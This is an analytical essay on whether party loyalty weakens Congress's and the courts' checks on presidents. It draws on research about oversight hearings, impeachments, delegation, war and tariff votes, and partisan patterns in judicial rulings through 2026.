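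The results depend heavily on what is counted. Suppose two Congresses each face one big scandal, and the first holds five days of hearings while the second holds 60. If the newspaper covers both scandals for a month, Mayhew's method gives each Congress a score of one, while a count of hearing days gives them five and 60. Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008) updated Mayhew's list and measured the size and intensity of the investigations on it. They found much more investigative activity under divided government, especially when the majority was cohesive. Cohesive majorities that agreed with the president investigated least.

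According to Kriner, Joel Aberbach found that congressional oversight of the executive branch rose sharply in the early 1970s, before the Watergate scandal broke, and stayed high into the 1990s. Government was divided for most of those years, but Congress was also hiring more committee staff, so party probably explains only part of the rise.

In *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, Light (2013) chose the 100 most significant investigations of government breakdowns from 1945 to 2012, including some by presidential commissions, and scored each out of 11 for qualities such as thoroughness, seriousness and freedom to investigate. The average score was 5.4 under divided government and 5.6 under unified government. Among investigations after Watergate, 46% of those under divided government had a fair amount or a great deal of impact, compared with 43% of those under unified government.

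Even the rate of investigations on Light's list differs little between divided and one-party government. His percentages imply that about 63 of the 100 took place under divided government, which prevailed for roughly 40 of the 68 years, or 59%.

Light's results are evidence against the idea that opposition majorities produce mostly political theatre, but they are weaker evidence on whether a president's own party investigates enough. A list of the most important investigations leaves out the hundreds of smaller ones, where a majority has the most freedom to choose, and any inquiry that never took place. A Republican Congress held some hearings on Abu Ghraib because leaked photographs made the abuse impossible to ignore. If members of the president's party investigate mainly when they have to, their few investigations will tend to concern serious matters and may score well for that reason.

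### Oversight of the last president

MacDonald and McGrath (2016) offer contrary evidence in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*. They examined why Congress holds so many oversight hearings under unified government, using keywords to find such hearings in each chamber from 1947 to 2010. Chambers averaged 292 hearing days a year.

MacDonald and McGrath separated the first two years after a party regains the presidency from later years in which it keeps control. In those first two years, a chamber held about 85 more days of oversight hearings a year than under settled one-party control. That total was statistically indistinguishable from the total under divided government. The increase was larger when the other party had held the White House longer. Their model predicts about 450 hearing days a year in the House after the other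 party has held the presidency for one term, and over 625 after 12 years.

They explain this as the majority's attempt to undo what the last president's officials did. Under Ronald Reagan, for example, a new general counsel at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, cut back enforcement without any change in the law. Once Bill Clinton appointed friendlier officials in 1993, Democratic committees could press the agency to restore enforcement and expect some cooperation. In separate data for 1999 to 2011, committees in this position concentrated on the agencies ideologically closest to them. MacDonald and McGrath do not claim to show that the agencies then changed their policies.

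Such hearings are substantive and may improve government, but they do little to check the sitting president, because the committee and the president want the same thing and the policies under review came from the opposing party. A simple count of oversight hearings will therefore understate the effect of party.

Most oversight hearings may be friendly or routine. Kriner and Schickler found 3,507 hearings with allegations of misconduct and 9,761 without any. The hearings without allegations had no measurable effect on the president's approval.

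### The same House under Trump and Biden

Democrats controlled the House in both the 116th Congress (2019–2020) and the 117th (2021–2022), but the president changed from Trump to Joe Biden. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, tracked House hearings and public letters in both Congresses. Reynolds and Maehr (2023) compared the two in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*. An earlier Brookings analysis looked at 20 committees over the first 18 months of each Congress.

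| House activity | 116th Congress (divided) | 117th Congress (unified) |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings overseeing the executive | 405 | 323 |
| Share of all committee hearings | 22% | 19% |
| Share of all committee letters | 63% | 32% |
| Agency officials as a share of oversight witnesses | 43% | 51% |
| Oversight as a share of the median committee's activity, first 18 months | 36.9% | 24.9% |

The pandemic exaggerated the fall in letters by inflating the first figure. Committees could not easily meet in 2020, so they held 45% fewer oversight hearings than in 2019 and sent 44% more oversight letters. For the same reason, the figure of 405 hearings under divided government is probably low.

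The investigation of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 distorts the figures for the 117th Congress in the other direction. The House committee that ran it sent roughly a fifth of the chamber's oversight letters over the two years, many of them about Trump and his former officials. The tracker counts these letters as oversight of the executive under unified government, although their main subject was a former president from the other party. Without them, the contrast between unified and divided government would be larger.

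Oversight fell as a share of activity at 15 of the 20 committees. It dropped from 62% to 29% at the Judiciary Committee and from 44% to 13% at Energy and Commerce. At Armed Services it rose from 18% to 32%, partly through general hearings on the military.

Part of the decline may reflect a sensible decision to spend time on legislation, since a party that has just won the presidency can pass laws. Oversight made up its smallest share of hearings in 2021, the first year of Democratic control, and recovered in 2022. The House also did not hold the burst of hearings that MacDonald and McGrath found in other newly unified Congresses. This is consistent with their results, because they found no significant burst when the other party had held the presidency for only one term.

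Committees also need enough staff, not just a motive, to investigate. Reynolds and Maehr cite research finding that investigations usually increase under divided government, but not in committees with few staff.

### The Republican Congress and the plans for 2027

Republicans controlled both chambers in the 119th Congress (2025–2026). One of the House Oversight Committee's largest inquiries in 2025 examined former President Biden's mental condition and the use of an autopen, a machine that reproduces signatures, on official documents. Like the hearings that MacDonald and McGrath describe, the inquiry concerned a past presidency of the other party.

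OPB's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) reports that members of both parties forced the current administration to release extensive files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. But Gooding (2026), in *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin*, noted that Republicans had at times been missing from committee hearings on immigration enforcement. These are reporters' observations and can't be compared with the Brookings percentages, but they describe a Congress that confronted the president only occasionally.

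Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January. Robert Garcia of California, who is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, greeted the election result with two words for the administration: "LAWYER UP." According to OPB, the likely subjects include the following:

- the Epstein files, including records that Democrats believe the Justice Department improperly withheld or blacked out, and Epstein's ties to Trump and other powerful people
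- the business interests of Trump and Trump's family, among them cryptocurrency projects, the social network Truth Social and ventures with foreign investors
- Elon Musk
- the war with Iran

Democrats also plan to investigate immigration. Gooding reports that, according to Representative Delia Ramirez, they intend to summon officials including Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security; his predecessor, Kristi Noem; the border chief, Tom Homan; and the White House adviser Stephen Miller. A White House spokesperson warned Democrats against "sham investigations". Trump has denied any wrongdoing related to Epstein.

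Madison's theory also predicts more hearings next year, so their subjects will be more informative than their number. If Democratic committees mostly investigate events of 2025 and 2026 that Republicans knew about but did not investigate, new evidence can't explain the change, so the cause is probably a new motive.

More subpoenas may not bring much more information. Several senior officials refused to appear before House committees in 2019 and 2020, which may partly explain why a smaller share of witnesses came from agencies in those years.

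### Impeachment

The House has impeached three presidents, one of them twice. The table lists the votes on each article that reached a Senate vote, with Andrew Johnson's three articles grouped together because all three had the same result. Johnson was a Democrat who became vice president on a joint ticket with the Republican Abraham Lincoln, so the table counts Democrats as his party.

| President and charge | House majority | House vote | President's party voting to impeach | Senate vote to convict | President's party voting to convict |
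|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, 1868 | Republican | 126–47 | 0 | 35–19 | 0 |
| Clinton, 1998–99, perjury | Republican | 228–206 | 5 | 45–55 | 0 |
| Clinton, 1998–99, obstruction of justice | Republican | 221–212 | 5 | 50–50 | 0 |
| Trump, 2019–20, abuse of power | Democratic | 230–197 | 0 | 48–52 | 1 |
| Trump, 2019–20, obstruction of Congress | Democratic | 229–198 | 0 | 47–53 | 0 |
| Trump, 2021, incitement of insurrection | Democratic | 232–197 | 10 | 57–43 | 7 |

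The president's opponents controlled the House during all four presidential impeachments. Government has been divided roughly 40% of the time. If opponents held the House that often and control made no difference, the chance of all four happening under an opposition House would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. It may be fairer to count the two Trump impeachments as one, since they involved the same president and the same House majority, which raises the chance to 6.4%. This suggests that control matters, but three presidents are too few to settle much.

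The pattern also doesn't show which party was at fault. Opposition majorities may have impeached too readily, or majorities may have let off other presidents from their own party.

Fifteen senators voted in both Clinton's impeachment trial and Trump's first. All seven Democrats voted to acquit Clinton and to convict Trump on both articles. Of the eight Republicans, seven voted to convict Clinton on at least one article and to acquit Trump on both. Only Susan Collins of Maine voted to acquit both presidents on every article. The charges were different, and a conscientious senator could have reached either combination of verdicts, but conscience alone probably doesn't explain why 14 of the 15 divided along party lines.

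Parties do not always vote as a bloc, however. In 1868 seven Republicans who had generally opposed Johnson voted to acquit him, and the Senate fell one vote short of the two-thirds needed to convict. In 1998, 81 House Republicans helped defeat an article accusing Clinton of abuse of power. In 2021 ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump, a president of their own party, and most of them were out of Congress within two years.

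Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 before the full House could vote on impeachment, but the House Judiciary Committee, which had 21 Democrats and 17 Republicans, had already approved three articles. All the Democrats and six Republicans supported the article on obstruction of justice, which passed 27–11. A seventh Republican joined them on the abuse of power article, which passed 28–10. The third article, on Nixon's defiance of the committee's subpoenas, most directly concerned the powers of Congress but received the least support of the three. It passed 21–17, with two Republicans in favour and two Democrats against.

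When a newly released tape showed Nixon approving a plan to obstruct the investigation, the committee's remaining Republicans said they would also vote to impeach. Strong enough evidence could evidently overcome party loyalty, at least in 1974, when parties were less unified. Republicans had also helped to find that evidence. A Republican lawyer on the staff of the Senate's Watergate committee asked the question that led a former White House aide to reveal that Nixon had been recording conversations. But Democrats controlled both chambers, so it is hard to know how far a Republican Congress would have pursued the matter.

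If the House impeaches Trump again in 2027, Senate Democrats will need 11 Republicans to convict, four more than voted that way in 2021.

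## Laws, spending and war: what Congress leaves to a president of its own party

Most investigations begin after a president has acted, but Congress can also restrain a president in advance through the laws it writes. For example, it can set a tariff rate itself or let the president choose one. When a law leaves such decisions to the president or an agency, political scientists call it delegation. If Congress checks presidents mostly for partisan reasons, it would delegate more to a president of its own party and be slower to take the power back.

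### How much discretion a law gives

Members of Congress have reasons to delegate power no matter who is president. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare the choice to a firm's decision to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Airline safety requires expertise, and politicians get blamed for crashes but earn little credit for safe flights, so Congress prefers to leave the details to an agency. Tax breaks please well-organised groups, so Congress writes those itself.

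An agency given discretion by Congress may use it in ways Congress dislikes. Reversing the agency takes a new law, which the president can veto. Legislators should therefore worry less about delegating when the president wants roughly what they want.

Epstein and O'Halloran tested this on 257 important laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law they calculated *r*, the share of its major provisions that gave the executive branch something to decide. They then checked the law for 14 kinds of constraint, such as expiry dates, spending caps and compulsory public hearings. If a law contained *k* of the 14, its discretion score was

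*r* × (1 − *k*/14).

Suppose a law has 40 major provisions and 10 of them delegate, so *r* is 25%. If it also contains seven kinds of constraint, the score falls by half, to 12.5%.

The average law scored 18%. Twenty-five laws scored zero, many of them on taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. Epstein and O'Halloran found that divided government lowered the score by about 4 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the average, after allowing for the complexity of the subject and for how far the committee's views differed from its party's. Those two factors mattered about as much as party conflict. Jimmy Carter got less discretion than expected from a Democratic Congress, and Richard Nixon got more than expected from one during his first term.

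The score is crude because choosing a safe level of air pollution and choosing the format of a report can each count as one delegating provision. Lavertu, who used the data in a later study, called the measure imperfect but said it covered policy issues far better than any other, at least for research on Congress. A bigger worry is that eight of the nine unified Congresses in the period were Democratic, and four of those met under John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, so some of the 4 points may reflect what Democrats of the 1960s wanted government to do.

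Congress also chooses who receives the power it delegates. Epstein and O'Halloran's book *Delegating Powers* (1999) asks whether Congress under divided government favours officials further from the president's control and relies more on judges and the states. If it does, a law could delegate as much power as before but give the president less of it, and the discretion score would not show the difference.

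### Writing rules for the next president

MacDonald and McGrath (2019) point out in *A Race for the Regs* that every unified government ends, so when a majority delegates broad authority to a president it trusts, it may eventually help an opponent. Congress can reduce this risk by setting a deadline that requires the agency to write its rules while the friendly president is still in office, or by making the rules hard to change once they exist.

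The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 may be an example of the second approach. It set general procedures for federal agencies, required them to let affected people take part in making rules, and gave courts a larger role in reviewing the results. Legal scholars have usually treated it as an uncontroversial effort to standardize fair procedures.

*The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast 1999) gives a more partisan account. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast.) In the 1930s, Democrats who supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal resisted procedural limits on its agencies because Roosevelt controlled the agencies, while the courts that would have enforced the limits were hostile to the programme. In 1940 Republicans and conservative Democrats passed the Walter–Logan bill, which would have imposed such limits,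 and Roosevelt vetoed it.

By 1946 Roosevelt was dead and Democrats feared losing the White House. Thirteen years of Democratic appointments had also made the courts friendlier. Procedures that slowed agencies would now hinder a Republican president who wanted to dismantle the New Deal. Democrats still held both chambers, by 244 seats to 189 in the House and 57 to 38 in the Senate according to *The Decision of 1946*, and Congress passed the Act by voice vote. Democrats lost both chambers that November, when Republicans gained 55 House seats and 12 Senate seats (Busch 2006, *1946 Midterm Gives GOP First Majority Since 1928 Elections*), but they kept the White House until 1953.

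This explains the Democrats' change of mind better than it explains the Republicans' consent. Schwartz (1999) argues in *Comment on "The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act," by McNollgast* that Republicans should have stalled. If they expected to win the presidency in 1948, they would have wanted agencies that could drop New Deal policies quickly. If they had lost, Democrats would probably still have offered the same deal. McNollgast reply that a Republican victory was uncertain and that the Act also made the New Deal harder to extend, but Republicans would have lost little by waiting.

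Schwartz also asks why a Congress worried about particular programmes would write one law for every agency. In 1947 Republicans directly targeted the agency they disliked most, the labour relations board. Schwartz suspects that lawyers had more influence on the 1946 Act than McNollgast acknowledge. The American Bar Association had drafted a bill on the subject in 1933, and more procedure meant more work for its members.

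The voice vote left no record of how each member voted, so McNollgast ran their statistical test on the Walter–Logan votes instead. Those votes can show that members' views on procedure followed their views on the New Deal in 1940, but not why Democrats changed sides six years later. The timing fits McNollgast's account well, but other accounts could also fit a single law.

### Whether divided governments pass fewer important laws

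Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* also seemed to show that party control hardly matters for lawmaking. Mayhew listed 267 important enactments between 1947 and 1990 in two "sweeps", the first using journalists' reviews at the end of each congressional session and the second using later judgements by policy specialists. McIntyre (2015), in *Divided Scholarship Over Divided Government*, quotes averages of 12.8 enactments for every two years of unified government and 11.7 for every two years of divided government.

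The result depends on which laws count as important. *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock* (Jones, 2001) reports that Sean Kelly reexamined Mayhew's data in 1993 with different criteria and found that divided government did reduce the number of significant laws. Mayhew stood by his original count in *Reply* (1993), subtitled "Let's Stick with the Longer List". *Unified Government, Divided Government, and Party Responsiveness* (Coleman, 1999) used several measures of importance and found that unified governments passed more significant laws and responded more to changes in the public mood.

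*Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* (Howell, Adler and colleagues, 2000) helps to explain the disagreement. The researchers sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period into four levels of importance. Divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30%, made no substantive difference to the next level down and increased the number of trivial laws. They also found that combining Mayhew's two sweeps had hidden opposite effects. Under divided government, laws that journalists considered landmarks at the time became rarer, while laws that only later specialists considered landmarks became more common.

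In *Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (2017), Stephen Ansolabehere, Maxwell Palmer and Benjamin Schneer found that unified control was associated with one more significant act per Congress in the nineteenth century and four more in the twentieth. But unified control did not explain the large swings in the number of significant acts over time. Richard Nixon got far more significant legislation from a Democratic Congress in 1969 than William McKinley got from a Republican one in 1897.

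None of this directly measures how well Congress checks a president, because a landmark law may expand presidential power or restrict it. Jones summarizes more relevant work by George Edwards, Andrew Barrett and Jeffrey Peake, who found that divided government increased the failure of bills the president opposed, but not of bills the president supported. So opposition majorities in the postwar decades did not simply block whatever the president wanted.

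James Curry and Frances Lee find in *Nonparty Government* that most laws, including landmark ones, still attract substantial support from both parties. Even cohesive majorities often fail to pass their own priorities. But a president can act without a new law, and the decision stands if Congress passes nothing.

### Party strength and the use of force

War is the clearest example. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents command the armed forces and have often sent them into action without waiting for a declaration. In 1973 a Democratic Congress overrode Nixon's veto to pass the War Powers Resolution. It requires presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents of both parties have disputed or evaded parts of it.

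In *While Dangers Gather* (2007), the political scientists William Howell and Jon Pevehouse studied American uses of force from 1945 to 2000. Presidents used major force more often when their party held more seats in Congress. Party strength had no clear effect on how often they ordered small operations, which end quickly and give Congress little time to object. A president who expects trouble from Congress may never start a war, so Howell and Pevehouse also examined foreign crises in which a president might have used force but did not.

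Douglas Kriner's *After the Rubicon* (2010) found that military operations tended to last longer when the president's party was stronger in Congress. Opponents in Congress rarely cut off funding, but their hearings, critical speeches and failed attempts to end a war can make it politically harder to continue. These actions may also encourage the enemy to hold out, which gives the president another reason to avoid a fight with Congress.

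These are correlations across a small number of large wars. The United States entered the Korean War in 1950 and escalated in Vietnam in 1965 under large Democratic majorities in Congress, but the Cold War would have pressed any president toward fighting. Still, an opposition Congress can come close to stopping a popular war. In January 1991 the Democratic Senate authorised the Gulf War by only 52 votes to 47, with ten Democrats in favour.

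A president's own party does not always go along with him, either. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia in October 1993, the Democratic Senate voted 76–23 to end funding for the operation the following March. Bill Clinton had already accepted that date, so the vote made his commitment legally binding. Robert Byrd, the Democrat who led the effort, was known for defending the Senate's powers against presidents of either party.

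### Congress after September 2001

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised George W. Bush to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. The Senate voted 98–0 and the House 420–1. The law named no country, set no expiry date, and let the president determine who was responsible. By Epstein and O'Halloran's standards, this was a very broad delegation of power.

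Party control can't explain it, because Democrats held the Senate, and they still did in October 2002, when Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq. The parties voted very differently on the invasion. Democrats split 29–21 for it in the Senate and 126–81 against it in the House, while only one Republican senator and six Republican representatives voted no. Still, fear of another attack, and of looking weak before an election, evidently moved many Democrats to support a president they otherwise opposed.

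The following years fit the party explanation better. Republicans controlled both chambers from 2003 to 2007, and for most of that time Congress let President Bush decide how to detain and try terrorism suspects. It passed a detailed law on military trials only in the autumn of 2006, after the Supreme Court had ruled against Bush's system, and that law gave him much of what he wanted.

After Democrats took control of Congress in 2007, they passed a spending bill with a timetable for leaving Iraq. Bush vetoed it, and the House fell far short of overriding the veto. Congress then paid for the war without the timetable. That August, the same Congress expanded the government's power to intercept foreign communications without individual warrants. The change of party gave Congress a stronger motive to resist Bush over Iraq, but not enough votes to override his veto, and on surveillance enough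 Democrats chose to give way for the bill to pass.

### Tariffs, war and money in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump presidency put three of Congress's main powers to the test in quick succession. The table gives some of the principal votes.

| Vote | Result | Republicans against Trump | Democrats with Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, April 2025: end emergency behind Canada tariffs | Passed 51–48 | 4 | 0 |
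| Senate, April 2025: end emergency behind worldwide tariffs | Failed 49–49 | 3 | 0 |
| Senate, October 2025: end emergency behind Brazil tariffs | Passed 52–48 | 5 | 0 |
| Senate, October 2025: Canada again | Passed 50–46 | 4 | 0 |
| Senate, October 2025: worldwide again | Passed 51–47 | 4 | 0 |
| House, February 2026: end emergency behind Canada tariffs | Passed 219–211 | 6 | 1 |
| Senate, June 2025: limit force against Iran | Failed 47–53 | 1 | 1 |
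| Senate, March 2026: limit the Iran war | Failed 47–53 | 1 | 1 |
| House, March 2026: limit the Iran war | Failed 212–219 | 2 | 4 |
| Senate, July 2025: cancel $9 billion of spending | Passed 51–48 | 2 | 0 |
| House, July 2025: cancel $9 billion of spending | Passed 216–213 | 2 | 0 |

Trump imposed the tariffs by declaring national emergencies under a 1977 law. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled this kind of arrangement unconstitutional, and Congress changed the procedure. It now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, so ending an emergency against a president's wishes normally takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the Senate of 2025 that required at least 20 Republican votes, but no more than five Republicans ever voted to end one of these emergencies.

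The emergency law sets a deadline for a vote, so party leaders cannot delay a resolution indefinitely. House Republicans got around this in March 2025 by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count towards the deadline. Similar rules blocked a House vote on the tariffs until the end of January 2026. In February three Republicans joined Democrats to defeat another extension, and the vote on Canada followed the next day. Nine days later, the Supreme Court held that the 1977 law did not authorise tariffs.

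The House rule is better evidence for the party thesis than the roll calls, because the majority used its control of procedure to avoid deciding whether to take back a power that the Constitution gives to Congress. The Senate votes may even exaggerate Republican resistance, since senators knew that the House would not act and that Trump could veto anything it did pass. Many Republicans had long favoured free trade, and some represented states that Canadian retaliation would hurt, yet strikingly few of them took this fairly low-risk opportunity to object.

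Dissent was even smaller on war. In February 2020, eight Republican senators voted to restrict Trump's use of force against Iran. Seven of them were still in the Senate in June 2025, when a similar resolution came up after American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Only one of them, Rand Paul of Kentucky, supported it. A ceasefire had begun by then, which gave the other six a reason to think the vote unnecessary. But most Republicans also opposed limits in March 2026, in the first week of a much larger war.

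Senators who vote against a president of their own party may soon reverse themselves. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, five Republican senators helped advance a resolution that would limit further action, by 52 votes to 47. Trump said that none of the five should ever be elected to office again. Within a week two of them, Josh Hawley and Todd Young, had changed sides, citing the administration's assurances that no American troops were in Venezuela. The Senate dismissed the resolution 51–50, with the vice president casting the deciding vote. Hawley and Young may have believed the assurances, but Trump's threat gave them another reason to change sides.

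Madison thought control of spending was Congress's most effective power, and a 1974 law protects it. A president who wants to cancel money that Congress has approved must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for 45 days while it considers the request. If Congress does nothing, the president has to spend the money. In 2018 a Republican Senate rejected such a request from Trump by 50 votes to 48, with two Republicans opposed. In July 2025 a larger Republican majority accepted one, cancelling about $8 billion of foreign aid and $1.1 billion for public broadcasting, though two Republicans in each chamber voted no.

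Congress was consulted about that money, but in late August 2025 Trump asked to cancel a further $4.9 billion of foreign aid so close to the end of the budget year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee on spending, said this was unlawful. Neither chamber voted on the request before the money lapsed. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had found that the administration broke the 1974 law by holding back other funds, including money for Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children.

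Republicans did sometimes get money released. In July 2025 ten Republican senators wrote to the White House to ask for billions of dollars in school grants that it was withholding, and within days it agreed to release what it still held. Unlike foreign aid, school grants benefit voters in every state, so these senators could please their own voters while defending Congress's decision.

Ferejohn and Hills, in *Blank Checks, Insufficient Balances*, note that members elected from separate states and districts have good reason to shirk defending Congress's powers. The school grants suggest that local interests can also lead members to defend those powers.

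### The same standard for Democrats

A similar dispute over emergency powers arose during Joe Biden's first two years, when Democrats controlled both chambers. In March 2022 the Senate voted 48–47, along party lines and with several Democrats absent, to end the national emergency over Covid-19. It did so again in November by 62–36, with at least a dozen Democratic votes. Democratic leaders in the House brought neither resolution to the floor.

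Republicans took control of the House in January 2023 and within a month passed their own resolution to end the emergency, with 11 Democrats in favour. The Senate agreed 68–23, and Biden signed it. By then he had announced that the emergency would end in May anyway, so Democrats had little reason left to oppose it. But before Republicans took over, a House controlled by the president's party had again kept a resolution on emergency powers from a vote.

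Student loans involved far more money. In July 2021 Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, said that a president could not forgive student debt without an act of Congress. In August 2022 Biden announced a plan to forgive an estimated $400 billion of it under a 2003 law on emergencies. Pelosi praised the plan, and the Democratic Congress did nothing to stop it. After Republicans won the House, Congress voted to cancel the plan in 2023, with support from two Democratic senators and Kyrsten Sinema, by then an independent. Biden vetoed the resolution, and the Supreme Court struck down the plan a few weeks later.

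Pelosi's reversal is hard to explain as loyalty to Congress. She had said publicly that the power belonged to Congress, then welcomed its use by a president who shared her policy goals. House Republicans similarly deferred to a president of their own party on tariffs. Because some of them disliked the policy, their restraint is stronger evidence of party loyalty.

Democrats were less united over war. In March 2010, when Barack Obama was president and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, the House rejected a resolution to withdraw from Afghanistan by 356 votes to 65. Democrats cast 60 of the 65 votes in favour.

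## Courts whose judges are chosen by parties

Federal judges hold office for life, so most of the pressures that keep members of Congress loyal to their party don't apply to them. They face no primary, raise no campaign money and need no favours from party leaders. Madison expected life tenure to end any debt that judges felt to those who appointed them, but a party doesn't need their gratitude if it can choose judges who already agree with it.

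### How a judge gets the job

According to an analysis for The Conversation, 85.7% of the 119 successful Supreme Court nominations since 1789 came when the president's party controlled the Senate. When it did not, fewer than half of nominees succeeded.

Opposition Senates confirmed nominees more readily in the decades when parties were loose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nominations to the Supreme Court During Years of Divided and Unified Party*, Republican presidents have sent 15 nominees to Democratic Senates since 1946, and the Senate confirmed 12 of them. The last one confirmed was Clarence Thomas in 1991. The next six justices all had a Senate of the president's party, as the National Constitution Center noted, and so did the four after that, up to Ketanji Brown Jackson in 2022. The only nominee in those years to face an opposition Senate was Merrick Garland, whom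 Barack Obama nominated in 2016. Senate Republicans refused to hold a hearing for him.

The minority party used to have some influence even under unified government, because ending debate on a nominee took 60 votes. In 2013 Senate Democrats lowered the threshold to a simple majority for lower-court judges, and in 2017 Republicans did the same for the Supreme Court. Republicans also ended the "blue slip" custom for appeals courts, which had let senators block nominees from their home states. The custom survives for district courts, where trials take place. Gregg Costa, a retired appeals judge, told *The New York Times* that these changes left fewer "compromise candidates".

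Even so, a party that wins an election doesn't gain control of the courts right away, because judges leave slowly. Brookings reported that a year into Trump's second term, almost 60% of district judges were still Democratic appointees, and the appeals courts were evenly split. From January, a Democratic Senate will be able to reject anyone Trump nominates.

### When a court can safely resist

Courts depend on other people to carry out their judgments, and Congress can retaliate against them in several ways, including changing the number of justices or removing the Supreme Court's power to hear certain appeals. Either step requires a law, and the parties will rarely agree on one when they share power, so judges can then rule against the president without much risk. But at those times an opposition Congress is already resisting the president. Levinson and Pildes therefore feared that strong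 judicial review would be available mainly when the country needed it least.

One of their cases comes from Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when Congress put much of the South under military rule. The army arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, for his editorials, and he appealed to the Supreme Court. In 1868, after the justices had heard arguments, Congress repealed the law that allowed the appeal, and in 1869 the Court dismissed the case. President Andrew Johnson was a Democrat, so government was formally divided, but Republicans had enough votes to override his vetoes and could act as if they controlled the whole government.

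Their other case is the New Deal. The Court struck down major parts of Franklin Roosevelt's programme in 1935 and 1936. In February 1937, after a landslide re-election, Roosevelt proposed adding up to six justices. Within weeks the Court began to uphold similar laws, with Justice Owen Roberts in the majority.

The threat can't fully explain the change, because Roberts had voted in the first of those cases in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced the plan, though the landslide in November may have influenced him. A Democratic Senate then shelved the plan. Retirements and deaths still let Roosevelt appoint seven new justices by 1941, which gave him a friendly court. A party that keeps power for long enough can replace judges as they leave, so it doesn't need to threaten them.

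The argument is strongest when one party has a very large majority. Republicans had only 53 senators in 2025 and 2026, and a law to punish the courts would normally have needed 60 votes. The justices therefore had much less to fear than in 1868 or 1937, so their rulings against Trump are weaker evidence against Levinson and Pildes than they first appear.

### *Youngstown* and the consent of Congress

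In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He told Congress, which his party controlled, but it did nothing. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and he returned the mills. Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices, and two of Truman's four appointees voted against him.

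Lawyers remember the case mostly for a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the answer may depend on events.
- If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

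Jackson put the seizure in the last group because Congress had already covered the subject with three statutory policies inconsistent with Truman's order.

Under Jackson's test, the consent of Congress counts as an independent judgment by people with their own reasons to refuse. Jackson saw the problem with this, writing in the same opinion that party loyalties, "sometimes more binding than law", extend a president's control into the other branches. But his test makes no allowance for party, so approval from members of the president's own party counts as much as approval from opponents.

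*Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) shows the difficulty. Yaser Hamdi was an American citizen whom the military had held without charge since his capture in Afghanistan in 2001. A 1971 law forbids the government to detain citizens unless an act of Congress allows it. Five justices found that permission in the September 2001 authorisation to use force, which does not mention detention. The president won only in part, because eight justices rejected the government's claim that it could hold Hamdi without giving him a fair chance to contest the facts.

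The original law passed almost unanimously, so party loyalty did not produce it, but party loyalty mattered more afterwards. If the Court's reading of the law was too broad, Congress could have corrected it, but by 2004 Republicans controlled both chambers and had little wish to take powers away from George W. Bush.

### A stricter rule for unified government

Levinson and Pildes proposed a default rule for when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Courts would read an unclear law as not granting the president the disputed power, and the president would have to ask Congress for it openly.

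The case for reading laws narrowly depends on which mistakes are easier to fix. If a court wrongly decides that a law does not allow some form of detention, a president with a friendly Congress can get a new law within months. If the court wrongly decides that the law does allow it, a friendly Congress will probably let the ruling stand. Under divided government the first mistake is harder to fix, so the case for reading laws narrowly is weaker.

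One objection is that the same words would then change meaning when the majority in Congress changed, which many judges would find hard to defend as law. A court could avoid this by demanding clear authorisation from every Congress, but that would sometimes frustrate a president whom Congress did mean to empower.

The rule also can't make Congress say no, as the 2006 law on military trials showed. But members did at least have to vote for that law in public, weeks before an election.

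### Lower courts since 2025

Hundreds of lawsuits over Trump's second-term policies have let researchers compare judges by the president who appointed them. Above the Law (2025) looked at 274 rulings on executive orders. Democracy Docket's *Trump’s Stunning Streak of Losses in Lower Courts* reports Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica's count of district court rulings. *Are Trump Judges Different?* (Klerman, 2026) examined lower-court votes on immigration policy from January to August 2025. In *The New York Times*, *Trump’s ‘Superstar’ Appellate Judges Have Voted 133 to 12 in His Favor* (Schwartz and Schartz, 2026) covered all of 2025 and included votes in the appeals courts, which review district judges' decisions.

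| Count | Republican appointees against Trump | Democratic appointees against Trump | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| District courts (Democracy Docket) | 72% | 80% | 8 |
| Executive orders (Above the Law) | 77% | 88% | 11 |
| Immigration, lower courts (Klerman) | 58% | 79% | 21 |
| Appeals courts (Schwartz and Schartz) | 32% | 73% | 41 |

The partisan gap is small in the district courts compared with Congress, where Republican votes against Trump seldom reached a tenth of the party. But the people suing Trump chose districts where they expected sympathetic judges, which raises his overall rate of losses.

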